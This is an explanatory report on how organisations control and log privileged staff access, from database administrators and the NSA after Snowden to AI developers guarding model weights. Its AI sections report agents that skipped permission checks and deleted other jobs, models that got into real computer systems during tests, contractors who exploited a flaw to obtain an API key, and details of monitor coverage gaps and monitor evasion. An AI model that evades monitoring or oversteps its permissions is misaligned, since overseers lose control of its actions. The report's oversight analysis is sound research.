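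Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that, in the company's equivalent of Apple's service, user data is not available to anyone but the user, "including Google", and that staff have no access even in an emergency. Ten NCC Group consultants spent 100 person-days reviewing the system for Google. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) found that it gives users strong protection against a rogue administrator, but that Google as an organisation could still expose their data, for example by making its central authorisation system vouch for an altered server. The consultants did not review the platform of isolated processors on which part of the system runs.

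They considered this remaining power unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware could add a hidden way to extract data. Calculating on data that stays encrypted would avoid the problem in theory, but they judged the known methods far too slow for running AI models. A payroll calculation is much simpler, but the company that employs the DBA must also be able to read its own payroll. The company can stop one administrator from changing a salary alone, but these designs would not stop its managers from ordering the developers, reviewers and keyholders to change it together.

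## Why do organisations leave the gap open?

Few organisations go as far as Google or Apple to keep administrators away from data. Many lack controls that are much older and cheaper, such as recording a DBA's commands and giving the log to someone else. Surveys of database staff found such controls missing at ordinary companies between 2008 and 2014, and a 2016 audit found similar gaps at the NSA, three years after Edward Snowden's leaks. Insiders have since accused Twitter, WhatsApp and a US labour agency of leaving powerful access unrecorded, which all three have disputed.

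### What database staff reported

The Independent Oracle Users Group (IOUG), an association of Oracle's customers, first surveyed its members about data security in 2008, and more than 300 replied. Hazard (2008) reported that 60% of respondents could not stop privileged users from reading or tampering with data in financial, personnel and other business applications. Wilson (2008), in *'Super Users' Could Threaten Database Security, Study Says*, reported that most could not detect it either.

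The group surveyed 316 members in 2009 and 430 in May 2010, and the 2010 figures were worse. *Oracle database admins acknowledge security gaps* (Dissent, 2010) quotes a Network World article reporting that about three quarters of respondents said their organisations could not prevent such reading or tampering. Two thirds could not detect abuse by DBAs and other privileged users, or prove that there was none, according to Database Trends and Applications' *2010 IOUG Data Security Study Finds Awareness of Internal Threats*.

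In 2013, 34% of 322 respondents said they could prevent tampering. Dark Reading's *7 Habits Of Highly Secure Database Administrators* (2013) reports that just over half of these organisations monitored privileged users' activities in some way, but only 37% tracked changes to sensitive tables or columns and 31% tracked who read them. One respondent's company logged when privileged users entered a database but "not the specifics of what they are doing".

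Of the 353 people the group surveyed in 2014, 65% could not tell whether privileged users were abusing their access, according to Oracle's results page, *DBA* (2014). Database Trends and Applications' *WANTED* concluded that organisations had made relatively little progress since 2008.

Oracle sponsored the 2009, 2010, 2013 and 2014 surveys. It sells products that restrict and audit DBAs, so it stood to benefit from alarming results. But most respondents worked with databases and knew what their employers recorded, and they were admitting to a weakness, which people seldom exaggerate.

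The surveys are a poor guide to trends. Even with a random sample, a survey of 353 people has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so two thirds in 2010 and 65% in 2014 are effectively the same. The share unable to prevent tampering rose from 60% in 2008 to about 75% in 2010, then fell to at most 66% in 2013. One company in seven is unlikely to have removed its controls in two years, so part of the change probably came from who answered or how the questions were worded.

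These figures are also more than a decade old, and Oracle's unified auditing was new when the group ran its last two surveys, so the figures can't show how many companies have the gap today. TIGTA's 2026 audit of the IRS shows only that the gap can persist at a large organisation that has already bought the tools.

### What the NSA did after Snowden

Snowden was a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the NSA in Hawaii. He copied about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). After he gave some of them to journalists, the NSA started 40 security initiatives under the name "Secure the Net". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said in August 2013 that the agency planned to cut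 its system administrators by about 90%.

The NSA's leadership wanted all 40 initiatives finished by June 2015. That month the agency told Congress's intelligence committees that it had completed 34. Congress asked the inspector general to check, and the auditors chose seven privileged-access initiatives they considered especially important. They visited four sites, interviewed administrators and tried to open server racks.

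| Initiative | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of administrator roles | Done; access now depended on an administrator's tasks |
| Count the system administrators | Done; some users lost rights they did not need |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require two-stage log-on for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users were not covered |
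| Monitor privileged users' activity with software | Not effectively done |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not effectively done; the number kept rising after users re-enrolled |
| Reduce the number of people who may move data on removable media | Not effectively done; the number rose for the next year |

The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users because it didn't know how many it had started with. Officials said the original count came from a manually updated spreadsheet that they no longer had. The agency removed some users' privileged access and made them reapply for it between July and September 2013, but it recorded the reduction as complete in July, while users were still applying.

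Something similar happened with removable media, which Snowden is widely thought to have used. The list of people allowed to use it had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. In early 2014 the NSA made everyone apply for permission again. It received fewer applications than its estimate of the previous total and counted the difference as a reduction, although it could not support the estimate.

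Schneier's *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden* quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who suggested that the NSA had lost the lists, that it never had them, or that somebody had deliberately made them unusable. The public version of the audit contains no evidence of sabotage. Loss seems the likelier explanation, because lists kept by hand often go missing.

The NSA accepted all the recommendations and called its progress "a good news story". It said it had acted quickly because the risk was urgent, that its needs changed daily, and that no single measure could remove the danger from insiders. It also asked the Department of Defense Inspector General to soften a sentence in the audit saying that it had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. The Inspector General refused and noted that the agency's plans still did not extend software monitoring to everyone with privileged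 access.

The NSA's defence is partly reasonable. Taking rights away from many people in a few weeks may have reduced the risk more than a careful plan that took a year. But an agency in a hurry can still save a copy of the list before it starts. The seven initiatives were not a random sample, so the audit can't show how many of the other 33 had similar problems.

These findings became public only in June 2017, when the government released a redacted version in response to a freedom of information request, according to Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found*.

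### Twitter and WhatsApp

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, was Twitter's head of security from late 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to US regulators. He wrote that during the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 he had wanted to restrict access to Twitter's live systems in case an employee sabotaged them, but learned that this was impossible because all the engineers had access and nobody logged who went in or what they did.

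Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. It also said engineers needed a specific business reason to use the live systems, and that code changes had to pass a review. Neither control would have recorded what an engineer did through direct access.

An earlier criminal case supports part of Zatko's account. US prosecutors charged a former Twitter engineer with looking up the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015 on behalf of Saudi Arabia, but he left the country before they could try him. His job did not require access to that data, which suggests that engineers' access was too broad. But investigators could count the accounts he had looked up, so Twitter must have logged some access. Zatko's account could still be consistent with this if the company logged the use of its internal tools but not of its servers.

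Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' personal data, such as contact details and profile photos, and could take it without leaving an audit trail. (WhatsApp encrypts messages between users' phones.) Meta said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were distorted. It also pointed out that the US Labor Department had dismissed his earlier retaliation complaint. That decision was about why he lost his job, so it doesn't settle what WhatsApp logged.

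### The accounts at the Labor Relations Board

Daniel Berulis made his accusation while still working as a cloud administrator at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a small US agency that handles disputes between employers and unions. His sworn declaration, in Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), concerns staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team.

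Berulis says that on 3 March 2025 an assistant chief information officer phoned him and passed on an instruction not to make logs or records of the accounts created for DOGE staff, so his evidence on this point is second-hand. As he describes it, the instruction covered records of the accounts, but not necessarily of everything their holders did. News reports often stated his claim more broadly.

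According to Berulis, the accounts were to have more power than the chief information officer's. The agency's own administrators had to give a reason and get approval each time they needed high-level access, and his lasted an hour at most. Staff suggested using the existing auditor roles, which could not change anything, but their superiors would not discuss the idea.

Over the following days he found that logs were missing, somebody had switched off a monitoring tool, and about 10 gigabytes of data had left the network. He could not establish who was responsible. He acknowledged that the agency had too many generic administrator accounts whose use nobody audited, so someone other than DOGE staff might have made the changes.

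The NLRB's spokesman denied that DOGE had requested or received access and said that an internal investigation had found no breach, according to MPR News' *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). The White House said in a statement carried by Michigan Public (2025) that DOGE's team had been "extremely public and transparent", including at the NLRB.

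A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). The report covers 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff were formally assigned to the NLRB. They requested access to seven personnel systems but never collected their laptops, and the logs showed no sign-ins. GAO did not examine March, the month in dispute, because the NLRB's own inspector general was already investigating it.

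GAO also could not verify how much access the two had received, because the NLRB had deleted their accounts on the personnel systems in August 2025, before the auditors asked to see them. beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which reproduces part of a WIRED article, describes this as the loss of records that would have shown what DOGE staff did. GAO describes the loss more narrowly, and it relied on surviving logs for the accounts that the two needed to enter the network. According to the same article, the inspector general's investigation was still open in July 2026.

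Outsiders have trouble judging any of the three accusations because the best evidence would be a complete log of what the engineers or DOGE staff did, and each accusation is that no such log exists. An employer that has one could settle much of the argument by showing it to a regulator.

### Who pays for the controls

The burden of auditing is the obvious explanation for weak controls, and some evidence supports it. In Wilson's article, Ron Bennatan of Guardium said that DBAs were reluctant to turn on built-in auditing because it was complicated and slowed their databases. Guardium sold an alternative, so he had a reason to stress these faults. According to Oracle's later figures, the slowdown is now small.

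Buying and running the tools still costs money. Berulis told NPR that for years the NLRB had been unable to afford tools for detecting insider threats, and that its staff had been looking for outside attackers. Larger organisations may have the money but spend it elsewhere. In the 2014 survey, 58% of respondents said databases needed the greatest precautions, but most companies spent more on securing networks and servers, according to Database Trends and Applications' *DBAs Take On Heroic Role in Enterprise Battle for Data Security*.

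Locking a server rack or saving a spreadsheet would have cost the NSA almost nothing, so cost explains little there. It also does not explain the gap at the IRS, which already had a PAM system.

A company may also decline to pay for a control because other people would bear most of the harm. Suppose a control costs £100,000 a year and cuts the annual chance of a serious theft by a DBA from 2% to 1%. The theft would cost the company £2.5 million and its customers £10 million. On average, the control saves the company £25,000 a year and its customers £100,000. The combined saving exceeds the cost of the control, but the company would lose £75,000 a year by buying it.

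Horizon is an extreme example, because subpostmasters usually paid for its errors and the Post Office had little financial reason to demand better logs from Fujitsu. Fines and lawsuits can move the cost back to the company, but only if somebody discovers the harm, which is less likely when the company keeps no log.

### Slower repairs and trusted colleagues

Administrators object to some controls because they slow down repairs, and managers judge administrators largely on whether systems stay up. Waiting for an approver during an outage makes the outage longer. If approval adds 15 minutes to each of 40 emergency repairs a year, users lose another ten hours of service. Anne Chambers and her colleagues at Fujitsu wanted to keep their most powerful role permanently because they used it for unusual repairs.

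But logging delays nobody's repairs, so this objection can't explain why two thirds of the surveyed organisations were unable to detect abuse.

Trust may explain more of the gap. A manager who has worked with a DBA for ten years may see monitoring as an insult to them, and may also depend on that DBA to install it. Most DBAs deserve the trust, but the risk grows with their number, so a manager may be right to trust each one and still be wrong to leave the whole group unmonitored. If each of 50 administrators has a 1 in 500 chance of stealing data in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10%.

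The surveys suggest that trust only partly explains the gap. In 2014, 54% of respondents named abuse of privileges by IT staff as a risk, so many of them did not assume that their colleagues were honest. Human error worried more of them, at 81%. Yet SecurityWeek's *IOUG Database Security Survey Highlights Challenges* reports that 71% had no safeguards against accidental damage to databases and applications, or did not know whether they had any. People who trust their colleagues can still want protection from accidents, so neglect, or what the survey's publishers called management inertia, fits this result better than trust does.

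### Audits that accept a document as proof

An organisation can pass many audits by showing that it has a policy, a product or a completed project. One survey respondent's company recorded only the times when privileged users logged in to a database, but it could have truthfully told an auditor that it audited their access. A better auditor would pick a DBA and a date and ask to see every command that person ran that day.

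The NSA's initiatives show how weak the first kind of evidence can be. Officials said they had declared some initiatives finished before writing the internal reports on them. At least four of the seven initiatives were complete according to the agency's documents, but the inspector general rejected two of those. The auditors discovered this by asking for the numbers behind the claims.

This explains the failures at the NSA and the IRS better than cost does. Still, a thorough audit achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The Post Office and the IRS both left known weaknesses in place for years. A deadline alone isn't enough. The NSA had one, and its compliance was partly nominal. Whoever sets the deadline also has to define a test that the organisation can fail, such as producing the commands run in a set share of last month's administrator sessions.

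### Exemptions for people at the top

Even a well-designed control may fail if a senior person asks for an exemption, because the staff who run it work for that person. This may have happened at the NLRB, where Berulis says his superiors told the IT staff to stay out of DOGE's way and not refuse it anything.

A better-documented attempt took place at Twitter in December 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company. Musk directed staff to give an outside journalist full access to the company's systems, according to a letter that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sent to Congress in February 2024. Security staff feared this would expose users' private information and break an FTC order that Twitter had agreed to. They arranged for employees to look things up for the outsiders, who never got direct access.

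The FTC's order probably mattered as much as the Twitter employees' courage. It let them present their objection as a legal duty, which is safer than telling a new owner that they disapprove. Federal security rules should have given the NLRB's staff a similar argument, but Berulis says they were told not to resist. A rule helps more when an outside body is already watching for violations, as the FTC was at Twitter.

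Exemptions can't explain most of the gaps in the surveys, because many of those organisations had no useful log to exempt anyone from. Exemptions still matter because they tend to involve the most powerful accounts. An organisation can make them harder to hide by automatically sending a notice of every new high-level account to someone outside the chain of command, such as its inspector general or a board committee. At the NLRB, such a notice would have shown whether anyone created the disputed accounts in March 2025.

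## How do AI developers control and log staff access to model weights?

An AI company's most valuable file is usually a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without the safeguards its developer applies to customers. Some staff have to work with the weights to train, test and run the model, so an AI developer faces much the same problem as a company with a DBA. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its controls on this access in some detail, along with several failures of its logging. It also says the controls are not designed to stop employees who have access to the systems that process the weights.

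### Ten controls and one exclusion

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* lists ten controls that protect the weights of its more capable models. Four resemble common controls on database administrators.

| Control | How it works | What the public description leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Second-person approval | Another employee must approve a request for access to weights | Who picks the approver, and how long the access lasts (Anthropic redacted some details) |
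| Hourly re-authentication | People with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour | Whether they also need a new reason or approval |
| Transfer limits | The network restricts how fast data can leave sensitive systems | How fast is too fast |
| Central logging | One system collects logs from across the company, and software flags unusual patterns | Whether it records every copy of the weights, and who can alter the logs |

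The transfer limits rely on the size of the weights, which can be several terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send out 2 terabytes of weights in about four and a half hours. At 10 megabits per second, it would take more than 18 days, so someone would have a much better chance of noticing.

Most of the other six controls make it harder for outsiders to get in or to use stolen credentials. For example, systems that contain weights accept log-ins only from devices that Anthropic manages and reject sensitive operations requested from outside approved network locations. An employee with approved access would normally meet both conditions.

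Anthropic calls this level of protection ASL-3 and intends it to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not state attackers or "sophisticated insiders". A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as those who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. The definition depends on access, not skill, so Muneeb Akhter, who had to ask an AI tool how to clear a server's logs, would count as sophisticated if he worked at Anthropic and could request access to such a system.

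The exclusion dates from May 2025, when Anthropic amended its safety policy about a week before it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It means Anthropic does not claim the controls would be enough against these employees, though the controls still apply to them and might catch some of them. That is more candid than claiming to be secure against everyone, but the published list of controls does not include the number of people the exclusion covers. Anthropic could watch ten people closely, but if the exclusion covers most of the research staff, it covers most of the people who could steal the weights from inside.

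### What changed during 2026

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers events up to 15 July. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report lists the same ten controls as February's and still puts sophisticated insiders out of scope. Anthropic added that no developer of the most advanced models meets the higher standard. It also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. In February's list, the only marked redaction concerned second-person approval.

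Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and it records more of what happens on individual machines. Most of this work began in April, when Anthropic decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features.

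Cutting standing access is probably the most useful of these changes against insiders, but Anthropic did not say how many accounts it had removed or how many remained. The NSA also announced a reduction in privileged users after Snowden's leaks, and its auditors later found that it could not show the number had fallen. Publishing the number of accounts with standing access before and after the cuts would let outsiders judge Anthropic's progress without helping an attacker much.

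Anthropic's larger goal is an "eyes on everything" state, which it plans to reach by the time its models can automate much of AI research. It would keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes this goal from the August report. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further than ASL-3 because they call for keeping the risk from stolen weights low even if malicious insiders have high levels of access.

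### Logging the agents that employees use

Engineers now use AI agents for much of the work they once did by typing commands. A log of the agents' actions is therefore partly a record of what staff ask for, and an employee whose agents are not logged has something like a database administrator's direct access.

In February, Anthropic said that an AI monitor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands its programming agent made for over 90% of employees. A small minority had opted out, some because they used the agent with customers' data, whose privacy the monitor could not yet protect. The monitor raised about 10,000 alerts a week. Other models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts.

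The supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in one test, but Anthropic did not test the model that filtered the supervisor's alerts until later, by August. According to thezvi, the filter cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real attacks. A company with 5,000 false alerts about its DBAs would face the same trade-off between reducing false alarms and missing real attacks.

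By August, coverage varied greatly by route. One monitor read a quarter of the potentially consequential actions that common coding agents took, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model seemed to be using tools. At the lower rate, if somebody made 100 harmful requests and the monitor sampled each independently, it would read at least one of them about 18% of the time. Other monitors covered some of the same traffic, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it had extended monitoring to most other internal uses of agents.

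Anthropic also acknowledged that there were simple ways to disable the monitoring, but described them only in the unredacted report. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, all less severe than those Anthropic already knew about.

One incident in the report shows the harm that can follow from missing coverage. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs. As at Opexus, staff noticed the problem because of the deletions.

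Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a record. It says new blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring of past activity still did not cover every employee or all use of the most sensitive clusters.

### Eleven months without filters or flags

The largest logging failure that Anthropic has disclosed involved the use of its models and did not expose their weights. Anthropic collects human feedback through outside vendors, whose workers talk with a model or rate its answers. Its more capable models normally run with blocking classifiers, programs that check conversations and stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with this protection in May 2025 but did not apply it to conversations on its human-feedback platforms until April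 2026.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models with these filters off. They generated about 133 million exchanges, an average of some 2,700 each, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The workers had been vetted by the vendors, not by Anthropic. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave).

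The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the recording of anything the classifiers would have flagged, so no warning could reach a reviewer. Anyone who checked the record of flagged traffic for those eleven months would have found nothing from these platforms, even if users had asked dangerous questions. Fujitsu's logs had the same defect in the years when they could not record what privileged users did to a branch's accounts.

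Anthropic could investigate only because the raw transcripts still existed. It used Claude Sonnet 5, one of its own models, to read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content.

| Result of the review | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 |
| From vendors' deliberate red-teaming | 378 |
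| Other | 62 |

Staff read all 62 unexplained transcripts and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks serious help with a weapon would take sustained work.

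How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which staff can't learn from reading the ones it flagged. Reading a random sample of the rest wouldn't help much either. If staff read 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 were harmful, but that could still mean up to about 133,000 harmful exchanges out of 133 million. Anthropic could test this better by counting the red-teaming conversations that contained dangerous requests and checking what share of them the model flagged.

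Like the storage records in the Schulte case, the raw transcripts were a second record, and the faulty setting didn't affect them. If Anthropic had kept them for only 30 days, it could have reviewed about one month of the eleven. The episode also suggests that a setting that exempts someone from a safeguard should never turn off the record of what they do. Researchers may have good reasons to see a model's unblocked answers, but few of those reasons require the company to keep no record of their requests.

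Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that the company had missed other, similar problems. Its February report had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk. It therefore raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

An outside tip in April 2026 revealed a smaller incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that programs use to reach a model, and used it on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. It said that nobody had obtained weights or customer data.

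### What OpenAI and Google have published

In August 2026 The Next Web wrote that none of Anthropic's rivals had published anything comparable about failures of their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, mainly describes how the company contains and monitors its models. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors everything its most advanced research models do, as well as all internal uses of models with tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and an internal advisory group handles any disagreement.

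OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every job in which a research model is running. The system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output stops too, so nobody can evade the system by crashing it. This is a stronger control than a monitor that lets work continue unrecorded when the monitor fails.

Control Room tracks models while they run, but an engineer can copy a file of weights without running the model. Copying would produce no model output for Control Room to stop, so other systems would have to record the copy.

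In a June 2024 post that deals more directly with staff, OpenAI said that employees needed approval from more than one person to access the storage that held research models' weights. It kept that storage off the public internet and allowed its research systems to connect only to a list of approved outside addresses. These controls closely resemble Anthropic's. The post is more than two years old, so it is weak evidence of who can access the weights now.

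Google DeepMind has published security targets that draw on work by RAND, a US research institute. In 2024, RAND researchers defined five security levels for model weights according to the attackers each should withstand. Level 2 covers competent individual hackers, level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders, and level 5 should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND also recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access.

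The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework, in May 2024, said a higher security level might involve changing its tools so that people outside the core research team could not access raw weights on their own. The September 2025 version recommended about level 2 for models that could seriously help with biological or cyber attacks, and higher levels for models that could greatly speed up AI research. For the first group, the recommended level was below the one at which RAND began to include insiders among the threats. Google's actual controls may be stronger, since it already requires a colleague's approval for many changes to its live systems, but that requirement doesn't show how closely it controls researchers who work with experimental models.

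### What laws and voluntary codes require

Governments have begun to ask developers about insiders, though mostly by requiring them to describe their own precautions.

| Rule | Status | Duties on access to weights | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers protecting unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
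| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, to take effect in January 2027 | A published framework similar to California's | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | A voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act | Developers should monitor access to unreleased weights, review it at least every six months and check the backgrounds of people who have it | Five days for a serious security breach, including stolen weights |

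SB 53 lets developers choose their own controls. A company could comply by following a modest framework, even if its rivals had stricter practices. The law also requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, a protection that the NLRB's staff could have used.

California counts unauthorised access to model weights as a critical safety incident, which developers must report, only if it leads to death or injury. An engineer could copy a model's weights and sell them, and the developer might have no duty under that provision to tell the state until somebody was hurt. The EU's code treats the theft itself as reportable. Under either rule, the developer first has to discover what happened, which took Certegy about five years.

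The EU code is also more specific about whom to defend against, calling for developers to set a security goal that includes insider threats. Anthropic, which has signed the code, could cite ASL-3, which covers unsophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines these as people who neither have nor can request access to the systems that process weights, while the code's background checks are for people who do have access. It isn't clear that a regulator would accept a goal that leaves out people with access.

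Companies handle these duties in separate documents. Anthropic says that its risk reports do not comprehensively address legal requirements and that it deals with SB 53 elsewhere. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It applies the framework's risk assessments to released models, but to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Those risks are different from the risk that an employee copies the weights of an unreleased model.

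### Who checks the developers' accounts

Outsiders have had little opportunity to test any of this. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August report, on the danger that its models might act against people's interests. The reviewers relied solely on the company's internal version of the report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR expects better terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

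A reviewer who sees only the report can check its reasoning but can't find an account or a log that the report leaves out. Anthropic also had an instance of its own Mythos 5 model review the same section, with access to internal documents, staff messages and code. The model took 24 minutes and objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident that the company could have described in general terms. The model had far better access than METR's reviewer but wasn't independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, can demand an external review of the reports but had not done so by August.

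In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said it also planned to work with METR on an independent review of incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic did not say that the review would cover which employees can copy the weights.

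## What does the database record predict for staff with weight access?

Outsiders know little about which employees can copy model weights or what the logs of their access contain. The history of database administrators is one of the better guides to what could go wrong, because databases and the systems that store weights have much the same structure.

Customers and most employees use a model through a serving interface, a program that passes each request to the model, returns the answer and can log both. The weights are files stored separately. An engineer who can read those files can load them into another program and run the model there, and the interface's log will have no entries for those requests.

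| Payroll system | AI developer | Similarity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Model-serving interface | Logs only the requests that pass through it | Requests are open-ended text, so even a complete log is hard to judge |
| Database | Weight store | Some staff can reach it without the interface | Nobody needs to correct one number in it by hand |
| DBA | Research or infrastructure engineer | Needs unusual access for ordinary work | Often writes the software that logs the access |
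| Shared service account | Training-job identity (the login a training program uses to reach the weights) | The log names a program, not a person | A scheduler usually records who submitted each job |

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) sorts the harms into sabotage of AI research, direct misuse of a model to cause a catastrophe, and theft of the weights. Theft gets most of the attention, but limits on outgoing data would not stop an engineer from using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, because the engineer never has to move the weights.

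### Five predictions

The predictions below cover the companies that develop the most advanced models, through the end of 2029. The first four concern what an investigator would find at most of these companies. The percentages are judgements, since nobody has counted how often any of this happens.

| Prediction | Evidence from databases | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface logs will miss part of privileged use | SAP's change history missed edits made in its own administration tool | 95% | An auditor runs a model by every route open to staff, and the interface's log has an entry for each run |
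| Exemptions will grow out of legitimate work | Fujitsu's whole support team kept a role meant for emergencies | 85% | For two years, exemptions end on time and their number grows no faster than the staff |
| Shared job identities will weaken attribution | Payroll changes appear under one service account | 70% | The company can name the person responsible for at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen reads of weights |
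| Staff will keep records but seldom review them | Many of Microsoft's ledger customers never run the verification | 60% | Reviewers question most of a set of planted, unapproved reads within a week |
| Discovery will often come from a second record or an outsider | Junk mail, a website and an outage exposed three of the four prosecuted insiders | 75% | The main access log raises the first alarm in most of the first ten confirmed cases of staff misuse |

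Interface logs will almost certainly miss some activity, because researchers have to run models before an interface for them exists. A developer could prevent this only by making everyone, including the people who train the model, go through one logged route. Other logs can record what interface logs miss, as a database's own log can record a DBA's commands, but proposals for better logging are often designed for finished products. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes what to log for fourteen kinds of threat to applications built on language models. It lists insider access to model files as one route to theft but excludes attacks during training, when an engineer with access to an unreleased model may do most of their work.

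Exemptions usually begin with a good reason. For example, researchers need a "helpful-only" version of a model, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to measure what the model could do if misused. The setting that turned off the filters and flags on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms was also meant for ordinary internal work. Suppose 200 researchers each need three exemptions a year, and staff forget to close 1 in 20. After three years, 90 old exemptions would still be open, even if every request was proper. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. Forgotten exemptions would make such accidents more likely.

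Attribution is less certain to fail for weight access than for payroll records. On a shared computing cluster, a researcher typically submits a program to a scheduler, which finds free machines and starts it. The program may then read the weights under an identity that all training jobs share. If 40 jobs read the same weights on the day someone copies them, the store's log shows 40 reads by one identity. An investigator can match these reads to the scheduler's log by time and machine, but many payroll systems don't allow this kind of matching.

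However, the match shows only who submitted the job. Researchers often run code that colleagues wrote, so someone could add a line to shared code that makes a colleague's job copy the weights. The log would then show the innocent colleague's name, much as Horizon could record an engineer's transaction under a subpostmaster's name.

Of the record's predictions, AI is most likely to overturn the one about review, because a model can read far more log entries than a team of analysts can. But developers were slow to start reviewing logs this way. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), part of a survey of AI developers, asked which safeguards they required for broad internal use of their most advanced models. Only one company ticked logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days, and none ticked analysing all internal use for abnormal activity.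 One company pointed to its published framework and another said its safeguards varied by product and use, so these two may have done more than they ticked. OpenAI described its full monitoring of research models only a year later.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* asks developers to log all internal use of their most advanced models, analyse the logs and follow up on worrying patterns. Following up may be the hardest step to automate, because someone has to ask a colleague for an explanation and decide whether to believe it. In a related case, Anthropic used automated monitors to find flaws in the simulated tasks it uses to train its models. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings as false alarms, and the flawed tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

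Anthropic's security tests also illustrate the prediction about discovery, though the intrusions were by models, not staff. In July 2026 the company reported three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during tests. It investigated only after a disclosure by OpenAI. For most such tests, Anthropic had run automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts, after the tests ended.

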